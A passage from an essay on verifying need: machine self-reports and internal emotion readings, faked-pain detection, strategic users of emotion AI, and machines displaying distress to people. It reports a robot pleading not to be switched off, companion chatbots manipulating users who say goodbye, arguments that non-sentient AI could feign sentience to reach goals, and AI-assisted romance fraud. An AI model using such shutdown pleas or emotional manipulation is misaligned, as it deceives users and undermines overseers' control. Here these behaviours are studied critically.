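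Other needs have no such limits. If a robot asks for a larger battery reserve to do its work well, the receiver has to accept the robot's standard or apply its own. Measurement can show how far the robot's state is from either standard, but choosing between them requires a judgement about how much the robot is entitled to.

### Instruments for a machine's state

For a machine with a body, verified access is partly an ordinary engineering problem. The machine can automatically transmit measurements such as battery charge or motor temperature, which is called telemetry. A receiver can rely on these measurements only if the program that requests help cannot edit them, since otherwise the program could fake them like any other signal of need.

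Signed sensor readings offer more protection. The sensor uses a built-in secret key to attach a code to each measurement. A receiver can use the matching public key to check whether anyone changed the measurement on the way. If the receiver first sends a random number that the sensor must include in the signed reading, nobody can pass off an old reading as a new one.

The signature certifies that a particular sensor produced a particular number in answer to a particular request, but not that the sensor was measuring the right thing. A robot could warm its temperature sensor with a lamp, and the signature would still be valid. Even a genuine low battery reading does not show why the battery is low.

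The state of a language model is harder to verify because it is unclear what a sensor should measure. Language models have no energy level to keep within limits, so researchers have studied patterns of activity inside them and compared these with the models' self-reports.

### Asking the model

A model's report about its own state is useful for verification only if it contains information an outsider could not infer from the model's other behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, examined two apparent cases of introspection. In the first, a model described how it had produced a piece of creative writing, and they concluded that this was not introspection. In the second, a model correctly inferred its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, and they accepted this as a minimal form of introspection.

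*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, which requires a model to judge its own state better than another model can from the same prompt and text. If the other model judges it equally well, the first may be inferring its state from its own output. Its report would then be no better evidence of its state than the output itself.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from such comparisons. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the records lacked. In another, Song and colleagues compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities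 they assign to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

Researchers can test reports more directly by changing the state themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with concept injection, which adds the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal processing to see whether the model's report reflects it. The models could report accurately but did not do so consistently.

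*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text the same and altered the model's hidden activity at different positions. It identified internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and which position it names. This is good evidence that some reports depend on the internal state, but an experimenter's artificial change is much simpler to report than a need.

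Asking a model about its state can also change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) studied models that rated their own states on a numerical scale. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity in an emotional direction, its rating changed as expected. But the rating question also altered the states being measured, and the ratings were not specific to particular states. *Don't Ask* concludes that a self-report should not serve as a measure unless researchers have shown that it tracks the state the model was in before the question.

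A model's unreliable self-report can still justify a closer look, much as a child's complaint of a stomach ache justifies taking the child's temperature. But a report that is right only some of the time cannot confirm a need, even when the model has no incentive to mislead.

### Reading the model without asking

Researchers can avoid these problems by reading a model's internal activity directly. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a substantial body of work on external decoders, which estimate a model's internal states from outside. Unlike Yoshida and Man's decoder, these decoders can use the internal activity instead of an outward expression.

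*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one for desperation. These representations follow the emotional tone of a conversation and influence what the model writes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that artificially strengthening or weakening them changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves.

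Such a reading could reveal some false displays. If a model pleaded desperately for more computing time while its representation of desperation was inactive, an observer would have reason to doubt the plea. Finding the representation active would be less informative. The model has separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but those for the current speaker overlap with ones drawn from stories about third persons. A model writing a desperate character's lines might therefore produce much the same reading as one in difficulty itself.

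Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the representations. *Functional Emotion Without Character* regards them as evidence of emotion concepts, not complete emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* notes that they change the model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

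The larger gap in verifying need is that a representation of desperation has no set point. An active representation does not show that the model is running short of anything it depends on, or that help would restore it. A low battery reading does show both, because engineers know what the battery is for and the charge at which the robot will stop.

An internal reading could also become less reliable once help depended on it. If developers rewarded a model for obtaining help, and help depended on an active representation of desperation, training could strengthen that representation without creating any need, and the reading, like an outward display, would no longer be good evidence of need.

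## When the need to be read is a person's

Engineers can measure a robot's battery level, and researchers can read the activity inside a language model, even if they disagree about what it means. A machine that looks after a person has less direct evidence of need. In Yoshida and Man's first experiments, the simulator gave the Possessor its Partner's energy level as a number. Thermometers and glucose monitors provide similar readings for a few human needs, but no instrument measures suffering.

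Pain is hard to verify from the outside. *Facial Pain Expression Recognition in Real-Time Videos* quotes the International Association for the Study of Pain's definition of pain as an unpleasant experience that people associate with damage to the body, or describe in those terms. A scan can show the damage but not the experience. Two people with the same torn ligament may suffer very differently, and a person whose scan is clear may still be in severe pain. Doctors can ask the patient, watch the patient or run physiological tests. Asking is the preferred method, so the best available measure of pain is one that the patient controls completely.

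### Faces and feelings

Yoshida and Man's Possessor learned to read its Partner by studying its own expressions, which worked because both agents had the same encoder. A machine has no human face or human pain, so it has to learn from labelled examples of people. Labels based on what people say are themselves displays, and labels from observers are guesses based on displays. An experimenter who causes the pain knows about it without relying on a display, but can cause only brief, harmless pain.

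*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of the same emotion vary across people, cultures and situations. The same expression can also accompany different emotions or none, as when someone scowls while concentrating.

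Barrett told The Times that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019). Suppose, using invented figures, that people are angry 10 percent of the time and scowl 5 percent of the time when they are not. A machine that classified every scowl as anger would miss people's anger 75 percent of the time, and about 64 percent of the scowls it detected would come from people who were not angry.

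Even professional actors vary a great deal in how they express an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent and distinctive expressions. People's judgments of the photographs also depended on whether they knew the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, read faces according to a universal code.

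Other research is more favourable to reading faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces evidently carry more information than six simple categories can capture. But a pattern that holds across thousands of videos can still be a poor guide for a carer judging one person at a particular moment.

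### Faked pain as a test case

Pain is a fairly clean way to test whether a machine can tell a faked display from a real one, because experimenters can safely cause mild pain and people have reasons to fake it. *Unveiling the Truth in Pain* notes that a pained face can bring help, and compensation claims for chronic pain can involve large sums.

*Automatic decoding of facial movements reveals deceptive pain expressions* (Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues, 2014) used videos of people who either had an arm in ice water or were pretending to be in pain. IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain* reports that volunteers who watched the clips judged 51 percent of them correctly, no better than guessing. Training with pairs of clips, in which they learned which was fake, raised this only to 54 percent. A computer vision system that tracked the movements of facial muscles classified 85 percent correctly.

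The system could do this because the brain controls the face through two pathways, one for spontaneous expressions of felt emotion and one for deliberate movements. According to UC San Diego's *Computers spot false faces better than people*, real and faked expressions differ in how the movements unfold over time, not in any single muscle. The opening of the mouth was especially informative. In the biologists' terms, the fine timing of a pained face is partly an index, because most people cannot reproduce it at will.

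Computer vision has improved greatly since 2014, but the published results on this task have hardly changed. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, still cites the 85 percent figure. It also cites a similar experiment with 26 participants, in which a classifier reached 88 percent and human observers 49 percent. That experiment appears to be earlier work by members of the same team, so it doesn't show progress. A current system might do better, but a search of work published up to October 2026 found no newer accuracy figure.

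In *Analyzing facial action units in children to differentiate genuine and fake pain*, Alkhouli, Al-Nerabieah and Dashash (2023) recorded the facial movements of 300 Syrian children aged six to nine during an anaesthetic injection in a dental clinic. They then asked the children to imitate what they had felt. Several movements were associated with the level of pain. The setting was more realistic than a bucket of ice water, but they looked for associations and did not test how often a machine could identify faked pain. Unlike many people who fake pain, the children had also just felt the pain they were imitating.

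All of this work compares real pain with faked pain. A claimant who exaggerates the pain of a sore back would still show some of the spontaneous movements of real pain. A claimant who presses on a bruise before the examination would pass, because the pain would be real. A dishonest claimant who could practise in front of a detector might learn to beat it, as the evolved buyers in *EvoEmo* learned to get better prices from their opponents.

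### What a positive result says about one patient

Whether 85 percent accuracy is high enough to act on depends on how many people are faking. Suppose one display in ten is fake and the system misjudges 15 percent of both real and fake displays. Out of 1,000 displays, it would flag as fake 85 of the 100 fakes and 135 of the 900 genuine ones. So 61 percent of the people it flagged would be in real pain.

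| Share of displays that are fake | Share of flagged people who are in real pain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 2% | 90% |

The first row resembles the paired clips in the experiment, where half were fakes. When fakes are rare, the system faces the same difficulty as warblers do when cuckoos are rare. If one display in ten is fake, the system would have to be wrong less than 0.6 percent of the time to keep real sufferers below 5 percent of those it flags.

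Testing each person twice would help if the mistakes were independent. If only people flagged both times counted as fakers, the share of supposed fakers who were really in pain would fall from 61 to 22 percent. But the mistakes probably aren't independent, because someone whose face moves unusually will look unusual in both tests. Katja Wiech, the neuroscientist who wrote IASP's account, worries about these people. She admires the system as a research tool but points out that such methods tend to disregard individual peculiarities.

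The result of the test should also affect fewer decisions than one might expect. Count the relief of real pain as worth 1, count help given to a faker as worth nothing, and let c be the cost of helping. Without a detector, nine people in ten are in real pain, so helping is worthwhile when c is below 0.9. For somebody the detector has flagged, it is still worthwhile when c is below 0.61, and for somebody it has passed, when c is below 0.98. The detector therefore makes no difference to cheap help such as a blanket, a mild painkiller or a conversation. It matters only for help that costs nearly as much as the relief is worth. (This leaves out deterrence, which could justify refusing more often.)

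Disbelieving a patient's pain also does harm. Pain is a clue to disease, so a doctor who dismisses it may miss the disease. *Facial Pain Expression Recognition in Real-Time Videos* lists cancer, rheumatoid arthritis and endometriosis among diseases with painful symptoms, and notes that some of the conditions pain can reveal are under-recognised. A patient whose ordinary account of pain was dismissed may also give a more dramatic one next time, which makes honest patients harder to tell from dishonest ones.

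### People who exaggerate to machines

People may be more willing to deceive a machine than a human helper. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) found that people given a chance to cheat for money cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference, and dishonest participants preferred the machine when they had a choice. The experiments concerned money, not distress, so they do not show how often people fake suffering to a machine. But they suggest that rates of faking measured with doctors or shop staff may underestimate how often people would fake to software.

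Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, modelled what happens when a company uses "emotion AI" to read customers' emotions and decide who gets compensation. Customers who learn that anger brings refunds have a reason to act angrier than they are. Yu (2023), in *Algorithms and User Behaviors*, set out an earlier version of the model in full.

Each customer has a natural intensity η, which is how upset they would appear if nothing depended on it. The customer chooses a display x, and exaggerating costs (x − η)²/γ, where a larger γ means more skill at it. The machine reads the display with some error, and the company gives an amount of help equal to β times the reading plus a constant. If each unit of help is worth s to the customer, the best display is

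x = η + sβγ/2

so people exaggerate more when they have more at stake, when they are better at it, and when the company responds more strongly to what it sees. The company, for its part, wants the help to match η and loses the square of any difference.

This example uses invented numbers, with s = 6. Half of the customers have a natural intensity of 4, and the other half have a natural intensity of 6. In each group, half are poor at exaggerating (γ = 1) and half are skilled (γ = 3). The machine reads displays perfectly. The company knows how much people exaggerate on average and sets the constant to allow for it, so the average amount of help is always 5.

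| Customer | Right amount of help | Display if β = 1 | Help if β = 1 | Display if β = ⅓ | Help if β = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly upset, poor at exaggerating | 4 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Mildly upset, skilled | 4 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Very upset, poor at exaggerating | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Very upset, skilled | 6 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 5.7 |

When β is 1, a mildly upset customer who is good at exaggerating gets more than twice as much help as a very upset one who isn't. The company would do far better to ignore displays and give everyone the same amount of help, 5. It does best when β is one third. Two of the four kinds of customer then look identical, but the remaining differences are still somewhat useful.

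Customers also lose. Exaggerating wears them out, and because the company discounts the average exaggeration, they get no more help on average than if everyone had been honest. Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?* quotes Yu calling this a "rat race". The next table adds the customers' average loss to the company's, weighting the two equally as Yu does. The imperfect reader's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point.

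| Arrangement | β | Company's loss | Customers' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company ignores displays | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Perfect reader, β chosen by the company | 0.33 | 0.56 | 2.00 | 2.56 |
| Imperfect reader, β chosen by the company | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.48 | 2.14 |
| Perfect reader, β limited to 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 1.48 | 2.05 |

A less accurate machine lowers the total from 2.56 to 2.14. The company trusts it less, so customers gain less by exaggerating and do less of it. The last row shows that this lower trust, not the errors themselves, brings the total down. A perfectly accurate machine would lower the total further if the company followed it no more closely than it follows the inaccurate one. In this example the total is lowest, at 0.95, when β is about 0.05. Yu proves that whenever a company benefits from following displays at all, it will follow them more closely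 than is best for the company and its customers together.

In Yu's model, the company always loses when its reader gets worse, and society gains only when customers save more than the company loses. That tends to happen when people have a lot at stake. If s were 1 instead of 6 in the example, adding the same errors would raise the total from 0.44 to 0.63. The Texas McCombs article's summary of the result, "weak beats strong", is therefore too simple. In an interview for The Daily Upside's *Why Customer Service Needs Less Emotionally Savvy AI*, Yu recommends only "a moderate level of algorithmic noise".

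An angry public review can drive away other customers, so a company that encourages anger is hurt even when it gives the right refund. Yu represents this harm as an extra loss of λx². In the example, ignoring displays of anger becomes the company's best policy once λ reaches one thirtieth. Texas McCombs therefore suggests that emotion AI is better suited to private phone calls, and that human staff may handle complaints on social media with more sensitivity.

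Yu also finds that a machine's average error doesn't matter, because the company can correct for it. But the correction works for everyone only if the machine misreads everyone in the same way. If it consistently reads one customer as 1 point calmer than they appear, a general correction won't fix that. With a β of one third, that customer loses a third of a unit of help each time. The people Wiech worries about would be in this position.

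The model is mathematical, not experimental. It assumes that customers know roughly how the company responds and choose the display that suits them best, and that the company knows how needs and skills vary among its customers. Real people may be more honest or less calculating than it assumes. The model's strongest lesson for coupled agents is that machines responding more strongly to distress will be shown more of it, and not only because more people are suffering. This lesson depends little on these assumptions.

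### Limits on closer measurement

If displays are unreliable, a designer might try to measure people more closely, for example with wearable sensors or voice recordings. Some products already do this. Yu describes CompanionMx, an app that analyses people's speech and phone use for signs of anxiety.

Such measurement requires consent, and consent means little if people lose help by refusing. A machine might treat a refusal as a sign of faking, although people have many honest reasons for not wanting a device to monitor their moods. Closer measurement also threatens mental privacy, the ability to keep thoughts and feelings to oneself. People can fake distress because they have some control over what others see. They use the same control to hide grief from a colleague or fear from a child, and a measurement that nobody could fake would take that control away.

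A machine that reads feelings to help people also produces information that others may want for different purposes. Barrett and colleagues note that jurors and judges already use a defendant's face to judge guilt and remorse, and that people can lose their freedom when those judgments are wrong. A home-care robot's record of its owner's moods could also interest an insurer or an employer.

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of these uses. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban protects call-centre workers but not the customers they speak to. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk. It defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or voice, which does not obviously cover a chatbot that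 judges someone's distress from a typed message. The Act's preamble also classes pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so a detector of faked pain might escape the ban even though it would be judging people's sincerity.

The Act regulates where machines may read people's feelings. Yu's analysis suggests regulating how much depends on those readings, since companies have a reason to rely too heavily on emotional displays. He argues for limiting that reliance but against banning emotion AI altogether.

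### Designs for helping people

A designer who can't read suffering reliably still has several ways to limit exploitation, and each of them fails somebody.

The simplest defense is a low coupling weight, which makes the machine less responsive to distress. A low weight discourages exaggeration for the same reason a low β does. But the machine also responds less to honest people, and those in the worst condition lose the most. The weight of 0.25 that protected a hungry Possessor from every believable lie would also have made it refuse a starving Partner.

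Capped help fails people whose needs are unusually large, such as a patient whose operation has gone badly. When help is scarce, a lottery can reduce this problem. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) finds that with many applicants, the best policy is to allocate help at random among those in the middle range. An applicant who exaggerates slightly in that range then gains little, because the outcome depends on chance. But some people will lose the draw to others who needed the help less. The paper leaves open whether a lottery is still best when nobody can verify the claims and some people are better at misrepresenting themselves than others.

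Another approach is to ask about facts instead of judging feelings. Over a thousand communities in North America have used a set of questionnaires called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people to help first. The questions include where people sleep most often and how long it has been since they had a permanent home. A caseworker could check some of the answers, but could rarely check whether a look of despair is genuine. Critics say that the questionnaires are biased against some groups and oversimplify people's needs. This design also fails people whose problem is not on the form, or who are too ill, frightened or confused to describe their situation.

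A machine could also misjudge honest answers. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave language models real questionnaire responses from St. Louis and had them rank households by comparing them in pairs. The rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models and did not agree with the official scores. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than those scores, which were not very good predictors themselves. Tests with newer models might go better. But asking for facts only helps if the machine weighs them consistently, and a household could not be expected to understand a ranking that might change the next time the model ran.

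A designer could require outside evidence, such as a medical record or a report from somebody with nothing to gain, for help that uses a lot of resources. Help that uses few resources would still be available on request. This fits the calculation about flagged patients, in which such help was worthwhile even after a positive test. However, the requirement would deny the more demanding help to people with conditions that leave no trace, including many with chronic pain, and to people with no doctor to write the report. It can also delay help for people who have evidence but cannot wait for somebody to check it. An emergency exception with random audits afterwards would help people who cannot wait, but some fraud would succeed.

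The last design serves people's stated wishes rather than their feelings. If a man in tears asks to be left alone, the machine leaves him alone. This respects mental privacy and works even when a face is hard to read. It also removes one advantage good actors have, because a tearful request counts for no more than a calm one. People could still ask for too much, so the machine would still need limits on what it gives.

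A machine cannot rely on stated wishes when a person is unable to state any. *Pain Expressions in Dementia* describes observing nonverbal signs of pain as vital when severe dementia makes it hard for patients to speak, and researchers have validated several methods for doing so. Patients' beliefs about what the situation demands of them also affect these signs less than they affect spoken reports, and a patient with severe dementia is unlikely to be planning a deception. A machine that ignored such patients' faces would run a large risk of neglecting them to avoid a small risk of being exploited.

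The designs can therefore vary with the person and the kind of help. A grimace could be enough for a care robot to call a nurse to a patient who cannot speak, but not enough for it to release a strong painkiller. If the patient can speak, the robot could respond to the same grimace by asking a question. Because faces are weak evidence that someone is faking, the robot should not treat a calm or unconvincing face as a reason to refuse help. This arrangement would still miss a patient who can neither speak nor move their face, so someone would need to check on that patient without being asked.

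## When machines display need to people

People also respond to displays of distress from machines. Here the person is in the Possessor's position, and the robot or chatbot is in the Partner's. A machine can display distress whatever its condition, and it may have no condition that help could improve.

In *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, Scheutz gave an early warning about this, using the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Aibo robot dog as his examples of home robots. He argued that people form bonds with robots that the robots cannot return. Empathy and guilt normally discourage people from exploiting each other's affection, but robots have neither. A hacker could therefore take over a robot and use its owner's attachment to sell products. Scheutz proposed giving complex robots mechanisms for processing emotion, as a basis for feelings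 about themselves and others. This resembles mutual coupling, which does weaken the incentive to lie, but a hacker who controlled the robot might switch the mechanism off.

### A robot that asks to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond when a robot expresses fear. Each of 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

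Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the other 42. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one.

The experiment gives little support to the idea, which Scheutz's account might suggest, that a plea works through an existing bond. The robot had joked and talked about itself with some participants and been strictly businesslike with others. The friendlier robot was not significantly more likely to be left on. Among people who switched off a robot that objected, those who had met the businesslike version hesitated longer (14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2). Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression these people had formed of the robot.

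Some participants said they left the robot on out of compassion, but others said they were surprised, curious about what it would do next or afraid of making a mistake. The experiment also had no robot that asked to stay on without claiming to be afraid, for instance because it was saving data, so it can't separate the effect of displayed fear from the effect of any request. Participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and most of them still switched it off.

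Pressure from another person can outweigh sympathy for a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all of them followed instructions to give it the strongest electric shock.

A robot can also seem distressed when nobody has designed it to. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants interpreted a robot's standard shutdown movement in a dramatically negative way.

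### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers mostly earn more when people use them for longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps.

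On five of the six apps, 37.4 percent of replies to a farewell used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or 8 percent of all replies on the five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. These figures cover only conversations in which the user says goodbye. Real people did so in only 12 to 23 percent of recorded conversations with Flourish and two chatbots outside the six apps.

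De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

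| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something still to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

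The plea of need kept people for more than twice as long as the neutral farewell, but every other tactic worked at least as well. Participants' ratings of their own guilt did not explain the effect of any reply. Of those who answered the plea, 54 percent did so politely and 21 percent reacted against it. One participant assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough". People may have stayed longer partly because, as in ordinary conversation, "I need you" invites a response while "take care" closes the exchange.

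A company that cared only about how long users stayed would choose the hint over the plea, and one that also worried about losing customers would have a second reason to do so. Commercial pressure therefore does not clearly favour displays of need. The result might differ for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually arises in close relationships, and that Replika's users reported something like grief when the company removed a feature. They found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but they tested only the hint in that comparison.

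In the grid world, a Partner that faked hunger gained nothing from food it did not need, and the chatbot likewise gains nothing from the user's company. But the business that runs the chatbot does, so faking need can be worthwhile for the owner even when it would be pointless for the chatbot.

### Appeals on behalf of others

A model that writes a charity appeal displays someone else's need. That need may be real, and donors can check whether the charity exists and what it does. The experiments on such appeals are larger than those on machines that plead for themselves.

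*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and the model each held text conversations with members of the public, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group chatted about something neutral. Across 2,888 people, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence.

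The canvassers had to work by text, so people could not see or hear them as they would on a doorstep. The donors were giving away money they had just received. When the researchers offered people a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the conversations with the model nor those with the canvassers had a detectable effect.

The model's success is weak evidence about the effect of displays of distress, because it was instructed to explain what a donation concretely achieves. People rated it as more emotionally moving than the canvassers, but they also rated it higher on every other quality, so the ratings may only reflect that it had convinced them.

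In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI models raised donations to campaigning organisations by 4.9 percent of the bonus on offer. A second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition, including emotional appeals. All eight worked, raising the share who signed by 16 to 24 percentage points. A mixture of the strategies worked best, and emotional appeals evidently had no special advantage.

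Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared short written posts instead of conversations. Participants read six posts for cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In one study, a post by GPT-4.5 received 14.2 percent of the bonus on average, and one by a writer trained in behavioural science received 12.7 percent. In the other, where members of the public wrote the human posts in competition for a prize, the figures were 13.3 and 10.5 percent. Because all six posts drew on the same bonus, the studies are better evidence of which appeals people preferred than of whether a model would increase giving overall. The model's posts were more positive in tone than the human ones and no more negative.

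### What a plea used to cost

Before these systems existed, making a convincing plea took time and some skill, and a plea in a relative's voice had to come from the relative. Each requirement limited how many false pleas anyone could make.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with champion debaters on political questions. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the speaker had made things up.

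Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff found victims and won their trust, and a language model could do most of that work. The researchers also had 22 participants exchange messages for a week with a human operator and a language model, believing both to be human. Participants complied with 46 percent of the model's requests and 18 percent of the operator's. The sample is small, and the model mostly displayed friendship, but a person no longer has to do the slow work of building trust.

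In a family-emergency fraud, the caller pretends to be a relative, such as a grandchild, who has had an accident or is in jail and needs money at once. Voice cloning can make the caller sound like that relative. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in March 2023 that scammers were doing this with software that needs only a short recording, such as a clip posted online. The warning is evidence that scammers use this method, but it doesn't show how much more often a cloned voice succeeds than a stranger crying on a bad line.

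A familiar voice used to be close to an index, like the toad's croak, because few people could imitate someone else's. Software has turned it into a display that a caller can choose. A cloned voice can also persuade families that the caller is their relative. For most families identity is the main question, since few grandparents ask whether a grandchild in jail really needs the money. The Commission advised calling the relative back on a known number. An agreed family password would also work, as one seems to for fairy-wrens, if it has never been posted online.

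Lower costs make it profitable for scammers to target more people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful fraud brings in £2,000. If each attempt takes £10 worth of somebody's time, fraud is profitable only when more than one attempt in 200 succeeds. If software makes each attempt for 10 pence, the threshold falls to one in 20,000, and a scammer can afford to try nearly everybody.

Signals that take little effort to send can stay honest if liars lose enough by lying, but romance-baiting scammers rarely lose anything. Gressel and colleagues report that fewer than 0.05 percent of them are ever caught. At that rate, a penalty would have to be about 2,000 times a scammer's total gains to outweigh the temptation.

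The burden then falls on people with real emergencies. In the earlier example of acceptance thresholds, a receiver did best by rejecting 16 percent of genuine cases when half of all cases were false. If false calls became that common, a sensible family would hang up on a real grandchild about one time in six, unless it could check the call.

### Real needs and the gaming problem

Some machines may one day have real needs. Christov-Moore and colleagues want to build such machines, and Yoshida and Man's simulated agents are a first step. A robot like this might plead for help because it was running out of something it depended on. But if it had learned to speak from human text, its plea could be identical to that of a machine with no needs.

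The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch use the term "gaming problem" for cases where a system that feels nothing uses human-generated training data to imitate behaviour likely to persuade people that it feels (quoted in YFile, 2023). This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In another passage of the same essay, they argue that a system that isn't sentient could still aim to convince users that it is, because that belief could make many other goals easier to reach (quoted in LSE, 2023). One obvious example is keeping people on a companion app.

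Birch said in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, that animals do not raise the same difficulty. If a mouse behaves as though it were in pain, pain is the best explanation, because the mouse has not learned what persuades people. Language models are different because their training data may contain everything they need to persuade people.

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out a dilemma for proposals, such as one by the philosopher Susan Schneider, to avoid this problem by testing only systems that have never read about feelings. A language model that had never been exposed to talk of consciousness presumably could not understand the test, and one that had been exposed could pass it by imitation.

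A version of this dilemma applies to homeostatic machines. The five-number expressions of Yoshida and Man's agents are not derived from human text, so nobody could accuse the agents of copying human distress. But people wouldn't recognise the numbers as distress. The displays that move people are the ones modelled on people, which are also the easiest to imitate.

Suppose that one talking machine in a thousand has a real need and always pleads, while the others plead half the time. Hearing a plea then raises the chance that the need is real from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. A listener who ignored every plea would nearly always be right, but would neglect the one machine that needs help.

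The gaming problem is less serious for shortages than for suffering. A sealed meter can show that a robot's battery is nearly flat, but not that running flat is bad for the robot in a way that should concern people. To investigate that, Birch recommends looking for signs in a system's computation rather than in its behaviour, although readings of models' internal representations do not yet settle the question.

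### Whether to forbid the displays

The case for forbidding machines to display distress starts with how easily such displays persuade people. Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023) quotes Birch as saying that AI can already convince large numbers of people that it is sentient. He expects campaigns for AI rights and regrets that nobody has a decisive argument that these systems are not conscious. In the meantime, people could devote care to machines that cannot benefit from it, and companies could profit. Users would lose almost nothing if machines were banned from displaying need when people say goodbye.

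Milder measures might not be enough. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto"* suggests training users, having models step out of character and encouraging people to think of a model as playing a role. Its author expects these steps to help only a little and thinks governments may have to regulate. The author also doubts that false beliefs about consciousness are the main source of harm to users. The farewell experiment supports that doubt, since its participants knew they were talking to an AI and many were still too polite to leave without another word.

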